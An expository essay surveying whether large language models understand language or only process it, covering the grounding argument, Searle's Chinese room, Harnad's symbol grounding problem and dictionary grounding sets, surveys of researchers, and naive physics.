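# Do Large Language Models Understand Language or Only Process It? The Grounding Argument and Its Critics

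## What separates processing language from understanding it?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. They answer questions, translate, write code and hold long conversations, and their output usually reads as if it came from someone who knew what the words meant. Some people think LLMs do understand language, at least partly, while others think they only process it. Natural language processing (NLP) is any computation on human language, whether or not the system grasps the content. Natural language understanding (NLU), in the strong sense, is grasping what someone has said.

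The main sceptical argument is the grounding argument. People understand words through concepts, and they get those concepts, or at least the ones that the rest depend on, from seeing, touching and moving about in a physical world. Their explanations depend on the same concepts. For example, a listener must already have some grasp of weight and support to follow the remark that a shelf fell because its bracket was loose. A model trained only on text lacks this physical experience, so it has the words and the patterns among them but not the concepts that would make them mean anything to it. Critics disagree about which of these steps fails.

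### How a language model is built

A network computes with numbers, so the text has to become numbers first. A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." This becomes seven tokens, because "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den" and the full stop counts as a token. One common method for choosing the tokens starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair, regardless of meaning, until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

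Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position in a space with very many dimensions. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them so that tokens used in similar contexts end up close together. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so their vectors end up close together even though nobody has told the system what a drink is. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that you know a word "by the company it keeps", and the view that context reveals a word's meaning is called the distributional hypothesis. In a modern LLM the vector also changes with the sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan".

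What drives all this adjustment is a guessing game. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplied together, these guesses give the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

The training program compares each guess with the actual next token and calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives only about 0.7. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, of which the largest models have over a trillion, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. This stage, called pretraining, can run over trillions of tokens. It needs no human labels because the text provides both the input and the correct next token.

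A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To make it more helpful, developers train it further. They fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses. They also collect people's preferences between alternative answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the LLM towards answers that score well (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Sometimes another AI model replaces the human judges. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can score the answers, for instance +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. After these stages, the model has been shaped by whether a reader preferred an answer or a program ran, as well as by prediction.

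Many current models, called multimodal models, also train on images, video or sound. The grounding argument applies most directly to text-only models.

### Two uses of "understanding"

Researchers have long used the word "understanding", often in a modest sense. ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, played a psychotherapist by substituting words according to simple rules. It could answer "My head hurts" with "Why do you say your head hurts?", and people still credited it with human qualities. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, begun in 1968, was a more serious attempt. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the program took typed orders such as "Pick up a big red block" and carried them out in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. Winograd had written rules for grammar, inference and action, along with axioms, such as that no two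 blocks can be in the same place. What SHRDLU's words stood for was quite clear because he had decided it himself. Nobody managed to extend such rules to the whole of ordinary language. Statistical methods began to displace hand-written rules in the late 1980s, and neural networks took over in the 2010s.

Natural language understanding (NLU) also became the name of an engineering subfield, which covers tasks that turn language into a structure a computer can act on, such as parsing a sentence into subject, verb and object, picking out names and dates, judging whether a review is favourable, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Its counterpart is natural language generation. Van Duijn and colleagues classify next-word prediction as generation, so by the field's own classification, the systems now at the centre of the dispute about understanding belong to generation.

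A program can understand a sentence in the engineering sense without understanding it in the strong sense. For example, it can parse "The ball didn't fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big," tag "brown" as an adjective and label the tone as mildly negative without any apparent grasp of packing. It can even translate the sentence into French, where "it" must become *il* or *elle* because a ball (*ballon*) is masculine and a suitcase (*valise*) is feminine. A crude rule that the pronoun stands for the subject of the sentence produces *il*, which is correct. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase, but the rule still produces *il*, which is wrong. The rule got the first translation right without using the fact that large things do not fit into small ones.

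*NLU Is Not NLP++*, a polemical post by Walid Saba, a researcher who worked on conversational agents, argues that understanding language is a different problem from processing it, not a stronger version of the same one. Saba likens counting the words around "apple", or finding how often "FREE" occurs near a toll-free number, to counting the pixels of a certain red in a picture. A four-year-old can work out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a ball and a suitcase because the child knows how those objects behave. Saba also uses an example from logic to show that a system that treats equal values as interchangeable will get people's thoughts wrong. Mary may be teaching her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16, and √256 is equal to 16, but it is false that she is teaching him that 7 + 9 = √256.

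Current LLMs have learned from data to resolve pronouns like the one in the suitcase pattern, and they do so routinely. Saba called learning this from data "beyond ridiculous" because he estimated that more than 40 million combinations of words could affect the choice, but a network can generalise without encountering every combination. The distinction between processing language and understanding it still holds, but there is no longer an easy way to tell from the outside which of the two a system is doing.

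Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, show the same difficulty. Two of the best known benchmarks are the General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, and its successor SuperGLUE. They ask, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports that by 2022 Google's PaLM often equalled or beat people on such tasks. The paper also describes a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives an argument, say that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and then two statements, "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The system has to choose the statement that fits the argument. BERT, an earlier language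 model from Google, came close to human scores. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group rebuilt the test so that these cues no longer worked, BERT did roughly as well as random guessing.

That was a small model by present standards, and its failure does not carry over to later ones. Mitchell and Krakauer worry about the testing method. A larger model can pick up subtler cues that no human tester would notice, so a high score is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. It is still evidence, and it is stronger if the score holds up after testers have removed every cue they can think of.

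### Form, meaning, reference and intention

Four terms from the study of language recur in the debate. Suppose someone asks a manager about a former employee, and the manager writes only, "She was always on time."

The form of this message is the part that can be observed, which is the sequence of letters, or of tokens if a model reads it. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, such as between "she" and one particular woman. The communicative intention is what the manager means to get across, probably that punctuality was the best thing about her. A reader can parse the form perfectly without recognizing this intention.

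The definition of meaning is contested. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that meaning cannot be learned from form alone, define it as the relation between an expression and a communicative intention. Others locate it mainly in the relation between words and the world, or in the relations among words. The choice matters because a text-only model has direct access only to form. A large body of text may contain most of meaning if meaning lies in the relations among words, but at best traces of it if meaning lies in intentions or things. In that case, the question is how much a learner can recover from those traces.

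### Five things called grounding

"Grounding" causes more confusion than any of these, because people in neighbouring fields use it for different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city itself |
| Sensorimotor | A word with perception or action | "Football" and the movement of kicking, the sight of a pitch, the sound of the ball |
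| Relational | A word with other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's grasp of a remark with another's | A listener asks "Which Anna?" before the conversation goes on |
| Epistemic | Words with a store of facts | MYCIN, a 1970s program that matched a patient's symptoms against a base of medical rules |

People often talk past one another because they mean different kinds of grounding on this list. An engineer who has connected a chatbot to a company's documents will call its answers grounded, and in the epistemic sense they are. Next-token prediction gives LLMs extensive relational grounding, so hardly anyone denies that they have it. A chatbot that asks which Anna the user means is doing at least some communicative grounding. None of these examples addresses the sceptics' objection that the model has never seen, held or kicked anything.

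Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the question of whether a model's words mean anything apart from what human readers put into them concerns the referential sense of grounding. They point out that sensorimotor grounding ties one representation inside a system to another. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog, for example, does not explain how the image comes to be about dogs. They conclude only that the internal states of some LLMs can be about things in the world, and they treat whether LLMs understand language as a further question.

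If they are right, the grounding argument as people usually put it has a gap. Its premises are about sensorimotor experience, but its conclusion, that the words mean nothing to the model, is about reference or something beyond reference. The argument therefore needs an extra premise, that only perception and action can tie words to things. That premise may be true, but it is not obvious, and someone could accept every claim about how children learn the word "ball" and still reject it.

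### How opinion divides

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers in natural language processing whether some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing resources, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 people who finished the survey, the published results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all who had done so. Among those who took a side, 51% agreed. Respondents who guessed this figure were close on average, at 49%.

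When follow-up questions allowed the model to learn from images, or from sensor and motor data, as well as text, agreement rose 16 points to 67%. Something like the grounding argument was therefore decisive for roughly 16% of the field, who thought that a model might understand language if it had perception as well as text, but not from text alone. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could in principle measure understanding, so some respondents must have believed that a model could learn to understand language from text but that no text-based test could measure how much it understood.

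The even split is less informative than it looks. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use their own preferred definition, so two respondents could agree on every fact about LLMs and still give opposite answers. The question concerned what a model could do in principle, not any model of 2022. Opinion also varied by region, with 61% of respondents in the United States agreeing, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the membership of the field's main professional body, so a more representative sample might well have shown less than half in agreement.

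A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), asked a broader sample a different question. Between November 2024 and January 2025, it collected answers from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent, but just 36% marked language understanding as an ability those systems lacked, compared with 59% for reasoning. Højer and colleagues interpret the 36% figure as a shift since 2022.

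Respondents who left a box empty did not necessarily credit the system with the ability. The same list included embodiment, which the survey defined as being situated in a physical environment, and 47% of respondents did not mark that as lacking either, even though ChatGPT has no body. Many people therefore seem to have left boxes empty for reasons other than thinking that the system had the property. Both surveys also long predate the models of 2026. Van Duijn and colleagues (2026) still describe the field as "deeply divided" on whether a model that draws the right inferences from a text understands it.

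Mitchell and Krakauer's overview helps explain why better models have not ended the argument. One camp cites the models' performance and its improvement with scale. The other replies that performance is the wrong kind of evidence. It argues that people know what "tickle" means because they have bodies, while a model can only map the word to other words, and that anyone impressed by the fluency has fallen for the Eliza effect, the human tendency to see a mind behind even slightly humanlike behaviour. Mitchell and Krakauer hold that human understanding rests on concepts, which they define as compact mental models of how things cause one another. They compare this to astronomy's move from Ptolemy's many epicycles, which predicted well, to Newton's short account of why the planets move as they do.

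Mitchell and Krakauer then set out the questions the two camps would have to settle. It may be a category mistake to say that a system understands if it only associates tokens with tokens. Or the models may form something like human concepts without any physical experience, which raises the question of whether larger models form better ones. Or they may form no such concepts but use so many correlations that they can still do everything understanding does for people. Mitchell and Krakauer doubted that "shortcut" would still be the right word for a method that works everywhere, and suggested that such a system might have a nonhuman form of understanding. The third possibility is much less hypothetical than it was in 2022, when they were writing about GPT-3 and PaLM, because models have since lost much of the brittleness that then counted as a sign of missing concepts.

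## Can words get their meaning from other words alone?

The idea that a system could handle symbols perfectly and still understand nothing is older than LLMs. The philosopher John Searle presented its most famous version in 1980, when programmers still wrote language systems by hand. Ten years later, the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned it into a question about dictionaries and called it the symbol grounding problem.

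### The Chinese room

Searle's main example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he did not eat it, though the story never mentions this. Schank's program could draw such inferences because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" concluded that a program like this literally understood the story and explained how people understand stories.

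In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) tested this by imagining that he did a computer program's work himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. The people outside call them a script, a story and questions, but he doesn't know this. He follows rules, written in English, for matching characters across the batches by shape alone and for choosing which characters to pass back out. The rules are the program, and the characters he passes out are the answers. Even if the rules became so good, and he so practised, that his answers looked exactly like a native speaker's, he would not understand a word of the story. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

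The people outside also give him stories and questions in English. Readers find his Chinese answers as good as his English ones, but he knows that he is answering questions about a hamburger only when he works in English. Searle infers that no program is enough for understanding. In his view, machines can still understand, because the brain is a machine that understands thanks to its biological make-up, and an artificial device with the same causal powers would understand too.

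The argument doesn't depend on a programmer having written the rules. An LLM produces its answers through long sequences of simple arithmetic, and a person with the list of parameters, a pencil and enough time could do that arithmetic without knowing what the text was about. Searle had already considered a program that copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close the valves, and he still found no understanding anywhere. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that he was aiming at neural networks as well as rule-based programs.

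Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded to this "systems reply" by having the man memorise everything and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, Searle argued, and he still does not understand Chinese.

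This is weaker than it looks. If someone asks the man in English whether he understands Chinese, he will say no. If someone asks him in Chinese, the rules will produce a fluent yes. Searle trusts the first answer, but a defender of the systems reply can say that it is true only of the part of the man that speaks English. Searle replies that the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", and that the only reason to credit it with more is its behaviour, which is the evidence in dispute. But the only reason to deny it more is that the man is not aware of understanding anything, and the defender disputes that evidence too. The thought experiment shows that someone can run a program for Chinese without understanding Chinese, but concluding that nothing in the set-up understands requires a further assumption.

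A second group of critics, at Yale, proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk and hammer nails. Engineers have since connected language models to cameras and robot bodies. Searle noticed that critics who make this "robot reply" concede that handling symbols is not enough without causal links to the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes what the camera supplies as "just more Chinese".

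### A learner with only a dictionary

Searle gives little idea of what the man would need in order to understand the characters. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system that uses them, unlike the meaning of the words in a book, which depends on its readers.

Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, and looking those up only leads to more. If Chinese is the learner's second language, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless. People have deciphered ancient scripts under similar conditions, using a first language, statistics about how often signs occur, and a good idea of what an ancient people would have written about. If Chinese is to be the learner's first language, Harnad thought the task impossible.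 He added in a footnote that it would be just as impossible with all of Chinese literature available, conditions close to those in which a text-only model learns.

Unlike Searle, Harnad proposed a solution, which has three stages. A learner first forms what he called iconic representations, internal copies of the shapes that objects project onto the senses. By comparing two of these, the learner can tell one horse from another and judge how alike they are, but cannot recognise an animal as a horse, because the possible images of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. The learner therefore also needs a categorical representation, which detects the features that distinguish horses from things people might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features by trial and error, with feedback on whether it had given the right name. In the last stage,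 the learner combines names into descriptions. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then recognise the first zebra they see.

Harnad argued that a device could reliably produce the word "horse" in front of horses without yet meaning anything by it, just as a photograph does not mean its subject. The word must also be able to combine with others in statements, such as the one about zebras.

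This cure depends on much the same equipment that Searle had dismissed in the robot. Harnad, in *Language writ large* (2025), explains why he does not think Searle's answer works there. A computation is the same computation whatever carries it out, so Searle can take over the entire job of a chatbot. Seeing and moving are different, because a person can follow a robot's program without thereby becoming its camera or its motors. The man in the robot's head is therefore only a part of the robot, and his ignorance need not be the robot's. In effect Harnad accepts the systems reply for any system with parts that nobody could memorise, and rejects it for the rest. (Whether such a robot would also feel that it understood is a separate matter, and he leaves it open.)

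### How many words need grounding?

If definitions can carry meaning from some words to others, most words need no direct contact with the world. A very small dictionary can show how to count the words that do need it. The definitions below use only words that the dictionary itself defines, apart from grammatical words such as "not", "in" and "after", which the learner already knows.

| Word | Definition | Words it depends on |
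|---|---|---|
| light | not dark | dark |
| dark | not light | light |
| day | light time | light, time |
| night | dark time | dark, time |
| time | day after night after day | day, night |
| moon | a light in the night | light, night |

This is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, with an arrow running from each defining word to the word it helps to define. "Moon" has no arrow leading out of it, since no other definition uses it. A learner who knows the other five words can always work it out, so it can be set aside. The remaining five contain three loops:

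- light → dark → light
- time → day → time
- time → night → time

A learner who knows none of the words in a loop of definitions can't learn any of them from definitions alone, because each one is defined using another word in the loop. So a grounding set, meaning a set of known words from which definitions can supply all the rest, must include at least one word from every loop. Any set that meets this condition is also sufficient. The unknown words then form no loops, so at least one of them is defined entirely in known words. The learner can work out that word and repeat the process until every word is known.

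The learner must already know at least two words, because the loop between "light" and "dark" shares no word with the other two loops. Two words can be enough because "time" belongs to both of those other loops. A learner who knows "light" and "time" can work out "dark" (not light), then "day" and "night", then "moon". Knowing "dark" and "time" would work equally well, but knowing "light" and "day" would not, because "time" and "night" are each defined using the other.

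The same graph also illustrates the difference between Harnad's two learners. Without the entry for "moon", someone could swap "light" with "dark" and "day" with "night" throughout, and the pattern of arrows would be the same. A learner could not work out from those five definitions which word meant bright. The entry for "moon" removes this symmetry because it combines "light" with "night", the time of day linked to "dark". A decipherer who knows that the sky has a bright object at night, and no dark one by day, could then work out which word is "light". A learner with no knowledge of the sky would see that the pattern was asymmetrical but have nothing to connect it to.

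Harnad's group first described the problem as a graph in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008). In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues applied the method to four English dictionaries. They kept only the first meaning of each word, ignored grammatical words and word order, and removed words that had no definition. They then removed every word that wasn't used to define another, and repeated this until there were none left to remove. They called the remaining words, like the five in the example, the kernel.

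Finding the smallest grounding set inside the kernel is much harder. It is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every graph. The group expressed the search as an optimisation problem with one constraint for each loop, adding constraints only as they became necessary. This gave exact answers for the two smaller dictionaries. For the two larger ones, several days of computing produced sets close to the smallest possible.

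| Dictionary | Words counted | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, about 1.5% of the words or slightly fewer would be enough to define all the others. The editors of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries had meant to use a basic vocabulary of 2,000 words in every definition, though the researchers found that they had not kept to it. In principle, a learner who knew fewer than 500 words could learn the rest from definitions.

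The method counts a word as learned as soon as the learner knows the content words in its definition, but real definitions are only approximate. Someone who knows "light" and "night" might still take a street lamp for the moon. A parent also could not teach the few hundred words just by pointing. Most of the words in each set came from the core, a tightly linked group of words that define one another. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that core words are more frequent and learned earlier than the rest of the kernel, but less concrete. Every smallest set in the toy dictionary likewise includes "time", which nobody can point to. A child would do better with the larger set of "light", "day" and "night". The counts therefore measure how much a dictionary leaves unexplained, but they are poor evidence about which words people learn from experience.

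They make the grounding argument more precise. Its defenders need to claim only that the chain of definitions has to end in words that people learned some other way, not that people learn "misfortune" or "democracy" by perception. The graph does not support the argument's extra premise that this other way must be perception and action, since any source of meaning outside the dictionary would fit the graph equally well.

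### What ChatGPT borrows

In *Language writ large*, written as a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad rejects the idea that a text-only model is partly grounded, though by these figures it might seem only a few hundred words short. Grounding works from the bottom up, so a definition can pass on meaning only to someone who already knows what the words in it mean. A model with no directly grounded words gets no meaning from its definitions, however many it has, so it lacks indirect grounding too.

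A chatbot can still supply grounding to its users. If it tells a user that a zebra is a horse with stripes, the user learns something, as they would from a textbook, because they know what horses and stripes are. Harnad compares the model to a dictionary, whose words depend on what its compilers had seen and done. A chatbot's words depend in the same way on the people who wrote its training text. In Harnad's view, the words have meaning for those writers and for the users, but not for the model. He credits the model with a great deal of "know-how", the term he uses in another exchange with ChatGPT, *Minimal Grounding Sets, Universal Grammar, and ChatGPT*, but with no understanding.

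He also admits he cannot explain how a system with no grounding does so well. He guesses that language itself, in very large amounts, constrains what a model can learn. He suggests, for example, that statements may resemble the facts they describe in ways that become visible only at that scale.

The admission matters because Harnad once had evidence besides the argument about definitions. In 1990 he pointed to programs that described a scene sensibly but did not "know" that a telephone stays where it is after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He attributed such blunders to missing grounding and predicted that adding more symbols would only postpone the next one. Current LLMs rarely make that kind of mistake, largely because they learned from more symbols. This does not refute the claim that they are ungrounded, since Harnad had also said in 1990 that a machine might do everything engineers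 wanted without any meaning of its own, but it leaves only the argument about definitions to support the claim.

### Does a problem about symbols apply to LLMs?

Harnad raised the grounding problem for symbol systems, in which explicit rules combine arbitrary tokens according to their shape. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and wrote that a network does not face the problem as long as it is not meant to be one. LLMs are neural networks, so on a literal reading they do not face it either.

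The networks Harnad had in mind, however, learned from images and sounds, while a text-only model learns from tokens, which are as arbitrary as Chinese characters are to Searle. A system that learns by adjusting numbers can be stuck inside a dictionary just like one that follows rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the question for the lists of numbers inside an LLM and call it the vector grounding problem. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) goes further and treats text as ungrounded.

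Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, thinks this extension is a mistake. He argues that the problem belongs to the computational theory of mind, especially the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, in which people think by manipulating symbols in an unconscious "language of thought". Nobody speaks this inner language or corrects anyone's use of it, so it is unclear how its symbols get their meaning. English words would raise the same problem only if they got their meaning by being matched one by one with things, a theory Gubelmann rejects. In his view, English speakers have norms about when it is correct to say "This is a dog" but none for "tkr br drkg", which is why only the first has a meaning. People who follow such norms leave patterns in their writing, and an LLM can learn the norms from these patterns.

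The remaining question is whether the model's inner workings include symbols that need grounding. Fodor had posited a language of thought to explain why people can produce endlessly many new sentences and reason systematically from one to the next. Gubelmann found no good evidence that LLMs did either, so he saw no reason to posit inner symbols in them. He added that strong evidence of such symbols would reopen the question. This part of his case is weaker now, because models have become much better at long chains of deduction. A defender could reply that a network can reason systematically without inner symbols, but that would also weaken Fodor's reason for positing them in people.

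Gubelmann also cites the success of LLMs as evidence for his theory, which implies that they could in principle learn any language task. But Harnad's later position does not rule out any such task either, so this success does little to decide between the two views. Gubelmann treats whether LLMs can understand meaning as a separate question. His argument is about what gives words their meaning, and an English sentence can have a meaning even if the speaker, such as a parrot, does not understand it.

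Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them, to compare two routes to an answer. On the first, a person with a question consults human writing and interprets it. On the second, the person writes a prompt, the model produces text, and the person interprets that. Each route ends in a set of propositions, and the model's answer counts as sound if

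P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where h is the person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. In other words, the model must add nothing that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable sources. Suppose someone asks what photosynthesis needs, and the sources give light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is then sound but incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination, the usual name for a confident invention by a model.

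Another arrow in the diagram runs from people directly to the world and stands for experience. The model's route has no such arrow, and only the human reader takes the step from text to meaning. Floridi and colleagues conclude that LLMs circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it, by working on text that people had already grounded. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which they consider different from learning that Paris is the capital of France. Harnad agrees that LLMs are parasitic, but in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) he calls the experience arrow a "pale abstraction". He thinks grounding requires the ability to do things with the objects that words name, as well as receive input from them.

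Floridi and colleagues' mathematics does not prove their conclusion, because they chose which arrows to draw. Someone who thought that a model could itself interpret text would draw another one. The paper's definition of hallucination also measures agreement with the sources, not contact with the world. The paper discusses a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that gave correct programming advice on request. The definition counts this as a failure because the company's material did not cover programming, but it would count a false statement as sound if the sources supported it. So even if hallucinations are as unavoidable as the paper claims, that would be weak evidence that a model lacks grounding.

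Floridi and colleagues' reply to Gubelmann is stronger. They accept that meaning depends partly on norms, but distinguish taking part in a practice from being a tool that others use in it. A person who makes a claim can be asked to justify it and held responsible if it is false. A model that gets a low score in training has its parameters adjusted, but it bears no responsibility. One of their examples fits both sides. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers, and the airline had to honour it. Responsibility fell on the airline for using the system, as Floridi and colleagues would expect. But the chatbot's words had a definite enough meaning to cost the airline money, and Gubelmann holds that the norms of English are enough to give them that meaning.

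## Do explanations presuppose concepts that come from experience?

A chain of definitions has to end in words that the learner already knows, and a chain of explanations has to end somewhere too. A child who keeps asking "why?" eventually hears "it just does", and from then on has to rely on what they already grasp about how things behave. According to the grounding argument, that grasp comes from living in a physical world. Spelled out for explanations, the argument runs as follows:

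1. An explanation leaves its most basic concepts unexplained, so only a listener who already has them can understand it.
2. In much of language, these basic concepts belong to naive physics, the everyday grasp of how things support, push, contain and block one another, and how they fall.
3. People have these concepts through experience of the physical world.
4. A text-only system has had no such experience.
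5. Therefore it handles the words of an explanation without understanding it.

This argument is a reconstruction, since most supporters defend only one or two of its steps. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) describes how people leave out whatever they expect the listener to know, which is close to premise 1. In *The Structures of the Common-Sense World* (1995), the philosopher Barry Smith holds that understanding language rests on shared beliefs about the everyday world, as in premise 2. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes several people who support the other two premises, though he disagrees with them. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy think that word meaning must rest on perception and action, in machines as well as people. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher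 Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that LLMs have "no stable body or abiding world".

Melanie Mitchell comes closest to making the whole argument in *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, a Quanta Magazine column from the time of GPT-3. She writes that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine exposed only to language cannot gain that understanding. But she also appeals to knowledge that people may have from birth, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3.

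Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people often learn in one way what they could have learned in another. Most people learn that nettles sting by touching one, but they could have read about it instead. The argument again needs an extra premise, this time that nothing could have these concepts without experience of the physical world. Most of the dispute is about this premise.

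### One explanation, taken to the bottom

Suppose someone says, "The shelf collapsed because the books were too heavy," and the listener asks about everything the speaker took for granted.

| Question | Everyday answer | What the listener must already grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Too heavy for what? | For the shelf to hold | Support, and that it has a limit |
| Why did anything have to hold them? | They would have fallen | Things fall when nothing holds them up |
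| Why didn't they fall through the shelf earlier? | It was in the way | Solid things block one another |
| Why would lighter books have been all right? | They push down less | Weight as a kind of push |
| Where are the books now? | On the floor | Things go on existing when they move |
| Why do solid things block one another? | They just do | Nothing further |

Most people can't explain the last answer any further. A physicist could explain how the electrons in the books and the wood keep each other apart, but people understood sentences like this one long before anyone knew about electrons.

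Almost none of this is in the sentence, which has no words for falling, pushing or blocking. A listener who lacked these ideas might still rephrase it as "The weight of the books caused the shelf to fail." A better sign of understanding is being able to say what would have happened if the owner had stacked the books on the floor, removed half of them, added another bracket or filled the shelf with empty boxes.

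Mitchell's example is "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower." A model could link "it" to the truck merely because sports cars are associated with speed in text, and mail trucks with slowness. A listener who understands the sentence knows what happens when one vehicle passes another, and so why the slower one ends up behind. Mitchell adds that the listener must know that vehicles are objects and that the people who drive them have aims of their own. Aims are not part of physics, so naive physics can be at most a large part of what explanations presuppose.

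Not everything that a speaker leaves out comes from bodily experience. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the explanation "He wears shorts because he is in Malta," which works only if the listener knows that Malta is warm and that light clothes are pleasant in the heat. Perhaps only someone who has felt hot can fully appreciate the point about clothes, but plenty of people know about Malta's climate only from reading, because other writers state what this speaker leaves out. Mitchell thinks that the most basic facts, such as that vehicles are objects, probably appear nowhere in a model's training text. Even so, writers who take solidity for granted leave evidence of it whenever they describe a ball bouncing off a wall.

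Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that LLMs may imitate the style of human explanations without fully representing the underlying concepts. Their study leaves this open. They collected 200 answers from GPT-4, and at least two of three raters found an explanation in 137 of them. Of these, 79 listed contributing factors and 86 included an illustration, such as an example. But the study did not measure reliance on common sense, partly because raters in a trial run had often disagreed about which explanations relied on it. Kunz and Kuhlmann also point out that people overestimate their own understanding of devices such as flush toilets. Someone who has no idea how the tank refills can still understand that the toilet won't flush because the tank is empty, so it would be unfair to demand of a model a depth of understanding that most people lack.

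Some experimental evidence suggests that people use physical concepts when they explain. In *Communicating understanding of physical dynamics in natural language* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), 238 people played a computer game in which they positioned a paddle to catch balls of three different weights, either in a room or outdoors in a wind. Half of the players then explained to an imaginary newcomer where to put the paddle, and the other half described the game so that someone could recognise it in a shop. The explainers mentioned gravity, wind and force much more often. Players who had done better in the game also mentioned more of these hidden factors. Since the game was about physics, the result is weak evidence about explanations in general. Critics of the grounding argument can also use the experiment, because the players put what they had learned by playing into sentences, which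 a language model can learn from.

### Naive physics as a theory

The idea that ordinary people have a physics of their own is about a century old. In *Naive Physics*, Smith and Casati (1994) attribute what may be the first use of the term "naive physics" to Wolfgang Köhler, a psychologist who studied problem-solving in apes. In 1917 he complained that psychologists had not begun to investigate the physics of ordinary people, although it constantly shapes how people behave. In 1923 Otto Lipmann and Hellmuth Bogen published *Naive Physik*, a book on how schoolchildren deal with everyday objects and tasks. They considered naive physics a useful ability that schools should train.

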